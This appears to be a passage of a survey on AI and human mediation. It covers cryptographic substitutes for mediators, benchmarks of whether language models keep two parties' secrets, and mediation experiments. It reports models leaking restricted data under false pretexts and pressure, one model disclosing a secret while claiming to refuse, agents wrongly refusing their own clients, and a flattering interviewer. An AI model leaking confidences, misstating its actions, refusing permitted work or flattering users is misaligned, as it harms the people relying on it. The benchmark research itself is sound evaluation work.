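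Abraham, Dolev and Halpern review the answers and add several of their own in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007), which builds on their earlier work with Rica Gonen. The table applies when at most one participant deviates at a time.

| Participants | Without cryptography | With cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more | Conversation can replace the mediator exactly | Not needed |
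| Three | Exactly, if the others can punish a cheat, but with no fixed limit on its length | Approximately, even without a punishment |
| Two | In general, not even approximately | Approximately, but it may take very long |

In 1992, Imre Bárány proved the result for games with four players and no private information. Combined with a 1990 result by Françoise Forges, it also covers games in which the players have private information. With four players, no single player needs to know the whole plan, and the honest ones can outvote a liar.

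In the game of chicken described earlier, a mediator's private recommendations give each partner 5 on average. If the two partners can only talk to each other, with no third party to rely on, both hear the same messages, and whatever one still keeps private is unrelated to what the other keeps private. The conversation therefore works like a public draw, which can't give them more than 14/3 each on average.

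In 2000 Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin found a way around this with encryption. The first partner encrypts the three pairs of recommendations that a mediator would draw from, and shuffles them. The second partner picks one pair and re-encrypts it so that the first can't recognize it. He also adds a secret number to his own encrypted recommendation, then sends the pair back. She decrypts the pair, reads her recommendation and returns his, from which he subtracts the secret number. At each step they also prove to each other that they have followed the procedure.

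The first partner learns her recommendation before the second learns his, so she could stop the procedure before he gets it. In the game of chicken, he can punish her by holding firm, which limits her payoff to 2. She expects at least 4 if she follows the procedure, so she would do worse by stopping early.

A sale is harder because the natural punishment is to walk away. Suppose the buyer is the first to learn that the best rule gives a price of 0.6. His own valuation is 0.9, so he can work out that the seller's cost is 0.4. He stops the procedure and offers her 0.45. To punish him she would have to refuse, but she would gain 0.05 by accepting and nothing by refusing.

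When no punishment is available, the parties can reveal the result in small steps, so that neither ever knows much more than the other. Abraham and colleagues prove that the less one side is allowed to gain by stopping early, the longer the conversation has to be on average. Even with a punishment available, the length must depend on what is at stake, so an earlier two-person procedure by Amparo Urbano and José Vila, which had a fixed number of rounds, can't work in general.

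In *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023), the number of participants has to be more than three times the number who might collude. The buyer and seller could invite two outsiders to make a group of four, but if the buyer might win over one of the outsiders, two members could collude and the group would need seven.

### Proving the result without revealing the rule

Goethe once tried to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price, and the publisher was to make an offer without knowing it. The lawyer leaked the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells the story and shows how to arrange such a sale without the lawyer.

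The seller uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She first sends the buyer an encrypted copy of her rule, which he can't read and she can no longer change. She also sends a proof that the rule is incentive compatible and individually rational. The buyer then reports his valuation, and the seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the encrypted rule.

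In the uniform example, a seller whose cost is 0.4 does best to ask 0.7. If she posts that price openly, a buyer who knows how she chose it can work out her cost. If she hides it and he reports 0.6, he learns only that the price is above 0.6. The guarantees hold as long as neither side has enormous computing power. A buyer who tries to guess which of two rules she encrypted will be right with probability at most slightly above one half. If she departs from her rule, he will almost certainly detect it when he runs his check.

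A mediator between two people needs nearly the reverse, because its rule can be public but the reports must stay private. The same kind of proof should still work. Each party would give the other an encrypted copy of its report, and the mediator would prove that the price followed from both reports and the published rule. If the reports were 0.4 and 0.9, the mediator could no longer charge the buyer 0.683 instead of 0.6. But it would still know both reports, so it could leak them as Goethe's lawyer did. It could also prove that "no trade" was the correct result and then suggest a price anyway.

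These proofs suit questions that someone can write down exactly. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that an object can lift 10,000 pounds. He thinks he is buying a forklift but receives an elephant. He could have asked for proof of other properties, such as how much water the object drinks, but he didn't think to.

### A trusted model in place of cryptography

Many of the questions people bring to mediators, such as whether a draft agreement gives two divorcing parents enough time with their children, can't be written as a formula for cryptographers to work with. A language model can read the draft and both parents' accounts and give an opinion. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), researchers at Google and Google DeepMind propose using a capable model as the trusted third party for such questions. They set three conditions: the system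 restricts the model's inputs and outputs, it explicitly controls where information can flow, and the model keeps no memory afterwards.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines this idea with sealed hardware. It sets six requirements: the system must do the task correctly, protect the inputs and the computation, remain useful for other tasks, provide evidence of what it ran, add little overhead, and work for many parties. In the paper's own comparison, only its design meets all six; for example, a model without sealed hardware provides no proof of what it did. The design adds protection for sensitive inputs because a sealed chip can't stop a model from repeating a secret in its answer.

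### What attestation leaves unproved

| Method | What it gives the parties | What they must assume | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed chip with attestation | Proof of which program ran, hidden from its operator | The chip has no usable flaw | Whether the program is fair |
| Split mediators | No single mediator sees the reports | The mediators follow the procedure and don't collude | Whether the rule rewards honesty |
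| Two-party cryptography | No mediator at all | The encryption is secure | Who learns the result first |
| Zero-knowledge mechanism | Proof that the outcome follows a rule fixed in advance | The encryption is secure | Whether whoever runs the rule leaks the reports |
| Trusted capable model | Private answers to questions in ordinary language | The model is competent and its environment secure | Whether its judgement is even-handed |

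An attestation's usefulness depends on whether the parties can understand the program it identifies. If the program is a few lines of code that compare two numbers and apply the best rule, both sides can read it and see that it will refuse a sale between a seller at 0.5 and a buyer at 0.7, as it must to keep other buyers and sellers honest. Nobody can read billions of model weights in the same way. The fingerprint shows that both sides are dealing with the same model, but it would be just as valid if that model slightly favoured sellers.

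An attested program can also faithfully follow a rule that rewards misreporting. Even if the midpoint mediator ran in a flawless sealed environment, a buyer with a valuation of 0.9 who expected an honest seller would still do best to report 0.6. To show that honest reporting is in each side's interest, someone has to analyse the rule itself. Canetti and colleagues' method can include such a proof, but only if the rule is precise enough to prove things about, and a language model that weighs each case afresh has no such rule.

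If the parties can get a copy of an attested model, they can test it before they use it. They could give it a thousand invented disputes, swap the two sides' roles in each, and see whether the terms shift in favour of the buyer or the seller. Attestation makes such tests more useful because both sides know the model they tested is the one that will handle their case. The tests could still miss a bias that appears only in rare circumstances.

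The program must also run only once for each dispute. If the buyer could restart it with the seller's stored report, he could try different valuations until he found the lowest that still produced a deal. An operator that favoured one side could also rerun a language model, whose answers vary, until the model proposed the terms the operator wanted. Every run would pass attestation, and a model that keeps no memory can't detect the repetition, so something outside the model has to count the runs.

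## Do current language models keep two sides' secrets apart?

The theory assumes a mediator that tells each side exactly what its rule permits. A short program that compares two numbers does this, but a language model that has interviewed both sides chooses what to mention in each reply. Sealed hardware can prove which model ran, but it can't stop that model from revealing to the seller how much the buyer would pay.

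### One role for every user

Developers train chat models on conversations that label each message as coming from the developer, the user or the model. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that these formats have no separate label for each of several users. When a buyer and a seller share a model, the software labels both their messages "user" and writes their names into the text, so only the wording separates the buyer's confidences from the seller's. Training also usually gives each reply a single score for quality, rather than a separate score for each person it affects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also cites single-user training as a reason why one client's data turns up in another client's conversation.

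Yang and colleagues tried three ways of marking who wrote what, including explicit tags around each person's messages. The choice of method affected the results much less than the choice of model. None of the models they tested had a built-in role for each user, so the results don't show how much such roles would help.

### Guarding a secret

The Muses-Bench benchmark covers 26 models. In its access-control task, a model guards restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users then ask for the information over up to ten turns. In some of the 216 scenarios, unauthorized users falsely claim to have permission, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorized users who learn nothing restricted, and the utility score is the percentage of authorized users who get what they asked for.

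| Model | Maker | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 87.4 | 54.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.3 | 97.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest privacy score of all 26 models and the highest utility score. GPT-5.2 never leaked, but it failed nearly four in ten authorized users. GPT-5 Nano leaked despite having the lowest utility score, so a model can refuse often and still be unsafe. GLM-5.3 came closest to doing well on both measures. A mediator needs both privacy and utility because it must keep the buyer's limit from the seller while discussing it freely with the buyer.

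Models usually protect secrets less well as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last replies, while Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point and GPT-5.2 lost nothing. In one transcript, an older Claude model refused a request, then gave out the secret when asked again under a new pretext, while still insisting that it couldn't grant access. Testing a mediator only at the start of a conversation would miss failures like this.

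To test whether models leak because several users confuse them, Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios on four models with only one user speaking. Three of the models leaked more when they were alone with an attacker, and GPT-5.2's privacy score fell from 100 to 68. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved, from 78 to 90. Yang and colleagues suggest that the legitimate users' presence had kept the policy in view. This is a problem for mediation because the usual safeguard is to talk to each side separately.

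*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a mediator's job, which is to use a secret without revealing it. In its 562 simulated workplace chats, a model speaks for one employee and knows something private, such as a chronic illness. If a colleague asks about workload, the model should say that the employee would rather not take on more, without saying why. Strong hints count as leaks. With no special instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49 per cent of chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. The strictest privacy instructions cut both figures to about 9 per cent, but the share of useful answers fell from 82 to 66 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 75 to 66 per cent for Gemini.

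The stronger models sometimes leaked a secret even though, when asked directly, they could identify who was in the chat, who already knew the secret and who should not hear it. So a mediator can correctly answer questions about its confidentiality rules and still break them.

### What a leak rate does to honesty

Recall the seller with a cost of 0.4, who asks 0.7 if she knows nothing about the buyer and 0.8 if she hears that his valuation is above 0.8. Suppose the mediator promises to pass nothing on, but with probability q it lets slip what the buyer told it. If leaks are equally likely whatever he said, the seller learns nothing from silence and asks 0.7. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 who tells the truth therefore expects to gain

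(1 − q) × 0.2 + q × 0.1 = 0.2 − 0.1q.

Telling the truth lowers the buyer's expected gain by 0.1q compared with using a mediator that never leaks. If he instead claims that his valuation is below 0.8, the seller asks only 0.6 when the claim leaks, and the buyer's expected gain is 0.2 + 0.1q. He therefore expects to gain 0.2q more by lying than by telling the truth.

The table shows the share of Muses-Bench scenarios in which each model had leaked private information to someone by the final turn. Mediation is a different task, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often a model would leak as a mediator.

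| Model | Leak rate q | Gain from candour | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 11.3% | 0.189 | 0.211 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% | 0.164 | 0.236 |

If 1 stands for $10,000, a buyer who confides in a mediator with the last of these leak rates loses an average of $363 by doing so. He would be $726 better off if he lied instead.

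In this example, the buyer loses nothing by lying when there is no leak, so lying is worthwhile at any leak rate above zero. Under the best rule without a subsidy, a buyer who understates his valuation by d loses d²/2 in expected gain, which is almost nothing for a small lie but not for a big one. He therefore understates more as leaks become more likely. Suppose that with probability q the seller sees the buyer's report before making her own, and that she otherwise reports honestly. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 then does best to report about 0.87 if q is 0.1 and about 0.82 if q is 0.25. An occasional leak therefore does limited damage under this rule and none under a posted price.

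### Giving away a position without stating it

A model can also weaken a party's position without disclosing any facts. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) studies agents that bargain for one client against an opponent who probes for information. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, distinguishes six kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | States a fact it should withhold, such as the seller's minimum price |
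| Capitulation | Abandons its client's position under pressure, such as a false deadline |
| Posture | Suggests that its client is eager, rushed or flexible |
| Authoring | Writes the secret or the concession into a document, such as a sales listing |
| Moderation | Exposes a third person, such as a witness who asked for anonymity |
| Over-refusal | Declines a harmless request, often from its own client |

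Li and Shi tested each of 13 models on 36 cases under three sets of instructions and repeated the test five times. Both disclosures and refusals count as failures in the rates below.

| Failure rate | Models |
|---|---|
| 5–13% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.5), Mistral Large (11.0), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (12.0), DeepSeek V3.1 (12.3) |
| 16–20% | Qwen3-32B (16.5), Claude Opus (18.1), Llama 3.1 70B (19.2), Gemini 3 Flash (19.4), Claude Sonnet (19.5) |
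| 46% | GLM-4.6 |
| 53–76% | GPT-5 mini (53.6), GPT-5 (71.1), Qwen3.5-27B (75.3) |

The three models in the bottom row failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67 per cent of runs, while leaking in 3 per cent. The nine models in the top two rows refused in 14 per cent of runs and leaked in 12 per cent. These rates depend heavily on the setting. In the *MAGPIE* (2025) negotiations, GPT-5 leaked 25 per cent of the private information even when explicitly instructed to protect it, and 35 per cent when the instructions were implicit. Li and Shi describe the agents in that benchmark as cooperative, so GPT-5 may have been less guarded with them.

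Leaks of posture matter most for a mediator, because ordinary politeness can cause them. In Li and Shi's used-car example, an agent that describes the seller as "pretty motivated" gives the buyer a reason to hold out without naming a figure. Even a refusal to answer can reveal something, as when "I can neither confirm nor deny that she has a minimum" suggests that she has one.

Even a vague remark can give a buyer a reason to lie. Suppose the mediator in the running example never mentions the buyer's figure, but says "there is room to talk" 60 per cent of the time when he reports a valuation above 0.8 and 30 per cent of the time when he doesn't. A seller who knows this pattern and hears the remark raises the probability that his valuation is above 0.8 from 1/5 to 1/3, which is just enough to make 0.8 her best price. If she doesn't hear it, she asks about 0.66. A buyer with a valuation of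 0.9 now expects to gain 0.157 if he reports it truthfully and 0.2 if he claims to be below 0.8. He is as tempted to lie as he would be if the mediator disclosed his answer outright about one time in five, but a search of the transcript for his figure would find nothing.

Offers can reveal a limit too. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, describes a buyer with a secret budget of $3,000 whose agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps hint at the budget. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, standard prediction software given only the course of the bargaining estimated the limit to within 5 per cent of the possible range about 83 per cent of the time. Adding random amounts to the offers cut this to between 33 and 40 per cent, but the share of negotiations that succeeded fell from 97 to 90 per cent. The simulated agents followed a simple formula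 that ends exactly at the limit, so real negotiators' limits are probably harder to infer. The random amounts may also protect the limit less than these figures suggest, because the software was trained only on offers without them.

Better instructions help some models. Li and Shi wrote seven rules for delegates, such as never naming the client's limit as an offer and declining questions without saying what is being withheld. In a single run, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent, but they made the models that already refused too much refuse more. The rules also made agents mistake their own clients for opponents. In a separate set of 12 cases designed to provoke this mistake, the agent wrongly refused its own client nine times. This fell to three when each message included a line identifying the reader, which suggests that giving each user a proper role would be useful.

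Li and Shi also retrained smaller models in several ways. In a single run, one version leaked less and refused less than the model it started from, but no version had both a low leak rate and a low refusal rate. They conclude that the trade-off between leaking and refusing is structural. GLM-5.3's scores on Muses-Bench suggest that this trade-off is at least milder when the model has an explicit list of who may know what.

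### Moving the rules into code

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses ordinary code, rather than the model, to determine who may see what. One call to the model plans how to treat each user, and separate calls write the replies, each given only one user's messages. Code then checks every reply. If a reply to an unauthorized user contains a protected string of text, such as a password, the code replaces it with a standard refusal.

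Fan and colleagues ran the Muses-Bench access-control task on four models with and without this system.

| Model | Privacy without | Privacy with | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The protection raised utility for every model tested, although GPT-4.1 nano still failed about 41 per cent of authorized users. It also required more computing. With DeepSeek, each scenario needed about 51 model calls instead of 6 and five times as much text to process, though it finished slightly sooner because many calls ran at the same time.

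The perfect privacy scores are limited evidence because the filter removes exactly the replies that Fan and colleagues count as leaks, which are replies to an unauthorized user that contain a protected string. Before filtering, DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2, hardly better than without the system, so the separate calls alone did little to prevent leaks for this model. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a reworded or disguised secret could get past the filter, and they leave negotiation to future work.

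In a car sale, such a filter would stop "he would pay $9,000" but not "he has plenty of room". It could also leak information itself, since a filter that blocks only the true figure reveals something about that figure whenever it blocks a message. The arrangement described earlier is safer, because a short program holds both figures and the model that writes to the seller never receives the buyer's. That model can't leak the buyer's figure, even if it follows instructions badly. This works when a program can calculate the terms, but in a divorce with many issues, some model probably has to read both accounts to draft a sensible agreement.

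### Secrets that have to shape the proposal

Most of these tests check whether a model disclosed something on a list. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores 7,852 cases by which of the listed attributes the agent gave away. Muses-Bench fixes in advance who may see each secret. This approach doesn't suit a buyer's price limit, because the mediator mustn't tell the seller the limit but has to use it in choosing a price to propose to her. A mediator that follows the best rule does nothing wrong, even though the seller can work out the limit from that price.

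Researchers have let models draft proposals from both sides' information, but they have not measured what either side could infer from those proposals. Erdogan and colleagues had models propose trades in 30 simulated markets and scored the trades by total gain. A model acting as mediator did best with complete information about what the goods were worth to each side, and came close to the largest possible total gain. Agents that bargained directly did better with coarse information than with full information.

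For *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) recruited people online to play the buyer and seller of a fictional web domain. A model interviewed each side in confidence and then drafted revised terms for both to read. If a buyer mentioned a product launch in her interview, the draft might include an early transfer date, and the seller could guess from it that she is in a hurry. Yang and Nyarko didn't measure such inferences. In their experiment, the two sides had already agreed on a price, which limits how the seller could use that guess.

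The tests also cover only models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3, and developers have since released stronger ones. The newer models may leak less when asked directly, but that wouldn't show whether they also reveal less through their proposals and remarks.

A suitable test would keep the seller's side of a dispute fixed and change only the buyer's limit, for example from $7,000 to $9,000, over many runs. If the price is posted at $6,500, which the buyer would accept at either limit, nothing the seller reads should change. If a rule uses the limits both sides report, only the price and whether they trade should change. A second model could then try to guess the buyer's limit from all the mediator's messages to the seller, much as Alavi and Nozari had a model guess shoppers' limits from their agents' conversations. If it guessed better than it could from the price and the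 decision to trade alone, the mediator's wording would be revealing information about the buyer's limit, which would give the buyer a reason to lie.

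## What has happened when people and AI agents bargained through a mediator?

In the closest experimental test so far, confidentiality made people more honest with the mediator, but they reached no more agreements. In theory, confidentiality should increase both honesty and agreements, because a mediator can arrange more agreements when people are honest with it.

### A computer that ran the best plan

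In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) had 144 people, mostly students in New York, play a version of Hörner and colleagues' conflict game. Two players had to divide 100 points, and each knew only whether they were strong or weak. If they failed to agree, they fought and lost 30 of the points. Equally matched players then got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one got all of the remaining 70. Each player had a one-in-two chance of being strong in half the sessions and a one-in-three chance in the other half.

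In direct talks, the players sent each other a message about their strength, or stayed silent, and then made demands. In the mediated rounds, they sent the message in confidence to a computer, which ran the plan that produces the most peace in theory. The plan stayed on a screen for everyone to see. When the chances of being strong were even, it worked like this:

- If both players claimed to be weak, the computer proposed equal shares.
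- If only one claimed to be strong, it proposed 70 for that player and 30 for the other five times in eight, and equal shares the rest of the time.
- If both claimed to be strong, it proposed equal shares half the time. Otherwise it refused to mediate, and they fought.

In other rounds, a third participant acted as mediator and could respond to the messages in any way.

| | Weak players who admitted it (even chances) | Weak players who admitted it (one in three strong) | Peace (even chances) | Peace (one in three strong) |
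|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 31% | 30% | 57% | 49% |
| Human mediator | 38% | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Computer mediator, in theory | 100% | 100% | 88% | 78% |

Confidentiality roughly doubled the share of weak players who admitted their weakness. Players reached peace no more often with the computer than in direct talks, and significantly less often with a human mediator.

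In the sessions with even chances, many weak players still claimed to be strong, so the computer refused to mediate more often than it would have if all players had been honest. Strong players who had told the truth also rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

Strong players had a reason to reject equal splits. As in the earlier peacemaking example, if everyone is honest, fighting is worth the same to a strong player as an equal split, here 50 points. Casella and colleagues prove that if any players lie, however few, strong players do better to reject the equal split. At the rates of lying and rejection in the experiment, fighting was worth about 51 points to an honest strong player, while accepting was worth about 47 because the opponent might still reject the split.

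Individual players lost little through their mistakes. Given how the others behaved, 93 per cent of participants lost less than 5 per cent of their best possible payoff when they were strong, and 64 per cent lost less than 5 per cent when they were weak. The plan was so finely balanced that these small departures from it caused a great deal of conflict.

When only a third of players were strong, the computer's proposals already revealed what the opponent had claimed, so this balance didn't matter. But a strong player gained nothing by being honest, because he got 70 points from a weak opponent and 35 from a strong one whether he told the truth or claimed to be weak and then rejected every offer. The lie hurt only a weak opponent, who got nothing in a fight but might have received 30 points in a settlement. The computer classified about 31 per cent of strong players' messages as claims of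 weakness.

Casella and colleagues suggest testing plans that give people a positive reason to comply. For example, if each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, a mediator could always propose 70 and 30 when only one side claims strength, and propose equal shares one time in ten when both do. A weak player would then expect 40 points from telling the truth and 37.5 from lying, while a strong player would expect 53.25 from telling the truth and 52.5 from lying. A strong player offered an equal split would know that the opponent had also claimed strength, and would want to accept even if a fair number of those claims were false. Full compliance would bring peace 77.5 per cent of the time, which is ten percentage points below the theoretical best but well above the 55 per cent that the best plan achieved in practice.

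The human mediators had trouble quitting. They earned 60 points if both players accepted a proposal, 20 if either rejected it and 40 if they quit without making one, so quitting earned more on average than a proposal that was likely to fail. Yet with even chances, when both players claimed to be strong, the human mediators quit 36 per cent of the time, while the computer quit 50 per cent of the time. Some experiments give mediators no such reason to quit. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), which compares AI and human mediators in disputes between buyers and sellers, the human mediator gets no bonus if the parties walk away.

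Mediation has done better in a simpler setting, where only one side had private information. In a 2019 experiment by Blume and colleagues, cited by Casella and colleagues, a mediator that deliberately garbled messages made people more truthful and raised payoffs moderately.

### Used cars by telephone

Professional traders might cope better than students. In the American wholesale used-car trade, a car first goes through an auction of about 90 seconds. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, an auction-house employee phones the seller and the highest bidder in turn, relaying offers until one accepts or gives up. Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied 78,950 of these negotiations, which 119 employees handled between 2006 and 2010. About 59 per cent ended in a sale, at an average price of $5,659.

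The choice of mediator strongly affected how often negotiations ended in a deal. A mediator at the 25th percentile closed 41 per cent of negotiations, and one at the 75th percentile closed 75 per cent. Some of this gap arose because better mediators tended to get easier cases. After controlling for the car, the date, the buyer and the seller, the gap was still at least 22 percentage points, compared with about 6 from chance alone. Mediators had no detectable effect on prices.

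The most successful third of mediators got agreement in the first round in 67 per cent of negotiations, compared with 34 per cent for the least successful third. When the first round failed, the most successful mediators were less likely to keep the parties talking. The least successful third closed 47 per cent of their negotiations overall. Larsen and colleagues calculate that they would have closed 73 per cent if they had matched the most successful third's first-round agreement rate and changed nothing else.

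Larsen and colleagues connect this to commitment, reasoning that parties hold back at the start when they expect a mediator to try again after a refusal. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it. A persuasive mediator would also get agreement early, and the data don't show what the parties expected a particular mediator to do after a refusal.

Sellers may not be fully candid with an intermediary. Those who eventually sold their cars accepted about 80 per cent of the secret minimum price they had given the auction house. This is consistent with sellers overstating their limits, although a disappointing auction may also have persuaded some of them that the car was worth less than they had thought.

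The mediators weren't always candid. *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), an earlier version of the study, retells a negotiation that one of the mediators described to the researchers. The seller said she would take $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, and he answered that he would pay only $3,200. The mediator then told each of them that the other had accepted "your $3,200 offer".

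The buyer and seller both left thinking they had set the price. If the buyer had heard the seller's true figure, he might have asked for a lower price. But a buyer who knows this mediator adds $400 can subtract it, so the trick works only on people who don't expect it. An AI mediator that used it with thousands of buyers would soon become known for it. It could get much the same effect without lying by keeping the seller's figure to itself and asking the buyer for an offer.

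### Settling the price first

A mediator can also wait until the parties have made a deal. In 1985 the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed the "post-settlement settlement." The parties first bargain as usual and reach an agreement. A neutral third party then talks to each of them in confidence and proposes a revised agreement, which replaces the original only if both accept.

Settling the price first removes much of the reason to hide information. Suppose a buyer needs a web domain quickly because she is about to launch a product. While the price is open, she doesn't mention the launch, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is binding, he can't raise it without her consent, so she can ask for a quick transfer, and both gain if he also wants to finish quickly.

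Yang and Nyarko cite a procurement experiment that supports this reasoning. Suppliers knew which project location the buyer would value most, and could recommend it before or after an auction for the contract. If they revealed it before the auction, competition could drive down the price. Of the bidders asked before the auction, 42 per cent recommended it, compared with 94 per cent of winning suppliers asked afterwards.

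Early attempts to put Raiffa's idea into software had disappointing results. In a 1997 trial, 14 pairs with an inefficient first deal reached the post-settlement stage, and only three improved on that deal. In a larger study from 2016, 21 of 163 such pairs did. The software relied on preferences that people had stated before they bargained, and some reported that these had since changed. The parties also had to reopen talks, which revived the unpleasant parts of the negotiation.

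Yang and Nyarko designed their web-domain experiment to avoid both problems, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the third party. In January 2026, 344 people in the United States took part. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Pairs in the control group kept whatever deal they reached. In the treatment group, the model read the deal and the negotiation transcript, then held private three-minute interviews with the participants. It couldn't see their confidential role instructions, but they could paste in anything they wanted to share. A second instance of the model then drafted the replacement agreement.

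Both sides accepted the replacement in 65 of the 75 treated pairs in the analysis of agreements. Only one side accepted in nine pairs, and neither did in one. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two.

The mediator mostly added terms that people had left out. Only 16 per cent of the treated pairs' first deals contained anything besides a price, but every proposal from the mediator did. Seventy proposals specified payment or closing terms, and 65 covered how to transfer the domain and who would pay the fees.

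The survey compared 151 people in the treatment group with 168 in the control group, all of whom had reached a deal. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Control | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the final agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 | 0.74 |
| Agreement feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 | 0.71 |
| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 | 0.64 |
| Think the other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 | 0.35 |
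| Agreement is clear and easy to carry out | 6.17 | 6.21 | 0.04 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. For satisfaction with the agreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.11.

### Does settling first really make honesty safe?

The incentive to lie returns whenever an added term costs one side something. Suppose a quick transfer would be worth $300 to the buyer but would cost the seller $100 in extra work, so he won't agree to it at the original price. A mediator that split the difference would add $200 to the price. If the buyer claimed that speed was worth only $150, the mediator would add $125, so she would save $75 by lying.

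If the mediator never changes the price, neither side gains by misstating what a single term is worth to it. The buyer asks for the quick transfer if she wants it, and the seller agrees if it leaves him no worse off. This amounts to a posted price of zero for the extra term. As is usual with posted prices, some worthwhile changes fail, including the one in this example.

GPT-4.1 came close to following such a rule, but the participants' instructions included no guarantee that the price would stay fixed. Even with a fixed price, the parties can trade one concession for another when several terms are open. A seller who wants a public acknowledgement from the buyer might exaggerate how much trouble a quick transfer would be, so that the acknowledgement looks like fair compensation.

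Expecting a second stage can also change how the parties bargain in the first. If the buyer expects the mediator to add $300 to the value of the deal for her, she will pay up to $300 more to get a deal. In the uniform example's notation, a party with valuation b who expects a later gain of g bargains as if its valuation were b + g. A seller who realizes this can hold out for part of the later gain before the mediator arrives. A buyer with an urgent deadline therefore still has to hide it during the first stage. If the seller guesses that she is in a hurry, he does better to charge for a quick transfer while the price is still being negotiated than to give it away later.

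The treated participants knew from their instructions that an AI system would look for "win-win improvements" after the negotiation. There is no sign that they held back terms for it, since twelve of 75 treated pairs included something besides price in their first deal, compared with eight of 83 control pairs. But Yang and Nyarko compared each proposed price with the same pair's first price, which would not reveal an effect on the first stage. Such an effect would show up as a difference between the two groups' first prices. A direct test would tell some pairs about the mediator before they bargain and others only after they have agreed on a price.

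The participants also had less reason to hide things than real buyers and sellers do. Each earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that depended on how good the final agreement was for them. Their instructions said they were not competing for the bonus and both could earn it. In a real sale, a higher price makes the buyer worse off and the seller better off by the same amount.

Acceptance is also weaker evidence of a gain than it seems. The bonus depended on the full agreement, not just the price, so some people may have accepted a more detailed contract because they thought it would score better. The main results are people's reports of their satisfaction immediately afterwards. Yang and Nyarko point out that the control group had no comparable interview, so some of the increase in satisfaction may come from the extra attention or from hearing that the proposal was good for both sides.

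The experiment shows that a short private interview can find terms that people overlook but readily accept, though it doesn't show how honest people would be if their answers could cost them money.

### An interview before the bargaining

Human mediators often interview each side before the parties meet. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system for these interviews, built from several GPT-4o modules. One module talks to the participant, another estimates what the participant cares about, a third checks each reply before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator.

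In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to the system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups. The system estimated participants' preferences more accurately, with a root-mean-square error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the human mediators.

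The students had little reason to mislead either mediator, because the roommates didn't exist and nobody would use their answers to set terms. The result therefore shows how well a model understands someone who is cooperating with it, and a buyer who wants to hide the most he would pay is harder to understand.

The system also agreed with people too much. About 37 per cent of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators'. After talking to the system, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points. After talking to a human, they rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus took this as a sign that affirmation might make people more rigid. If so, a flattering interviewer could push both sides' reported demands further apart even if nobody lied.

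In a second study, the system had new instructions to challenge vague answers and to ask how the roommates might see things. This cut the share of affirming messages to about 17 per cent.

### When the bargainers are AI agents

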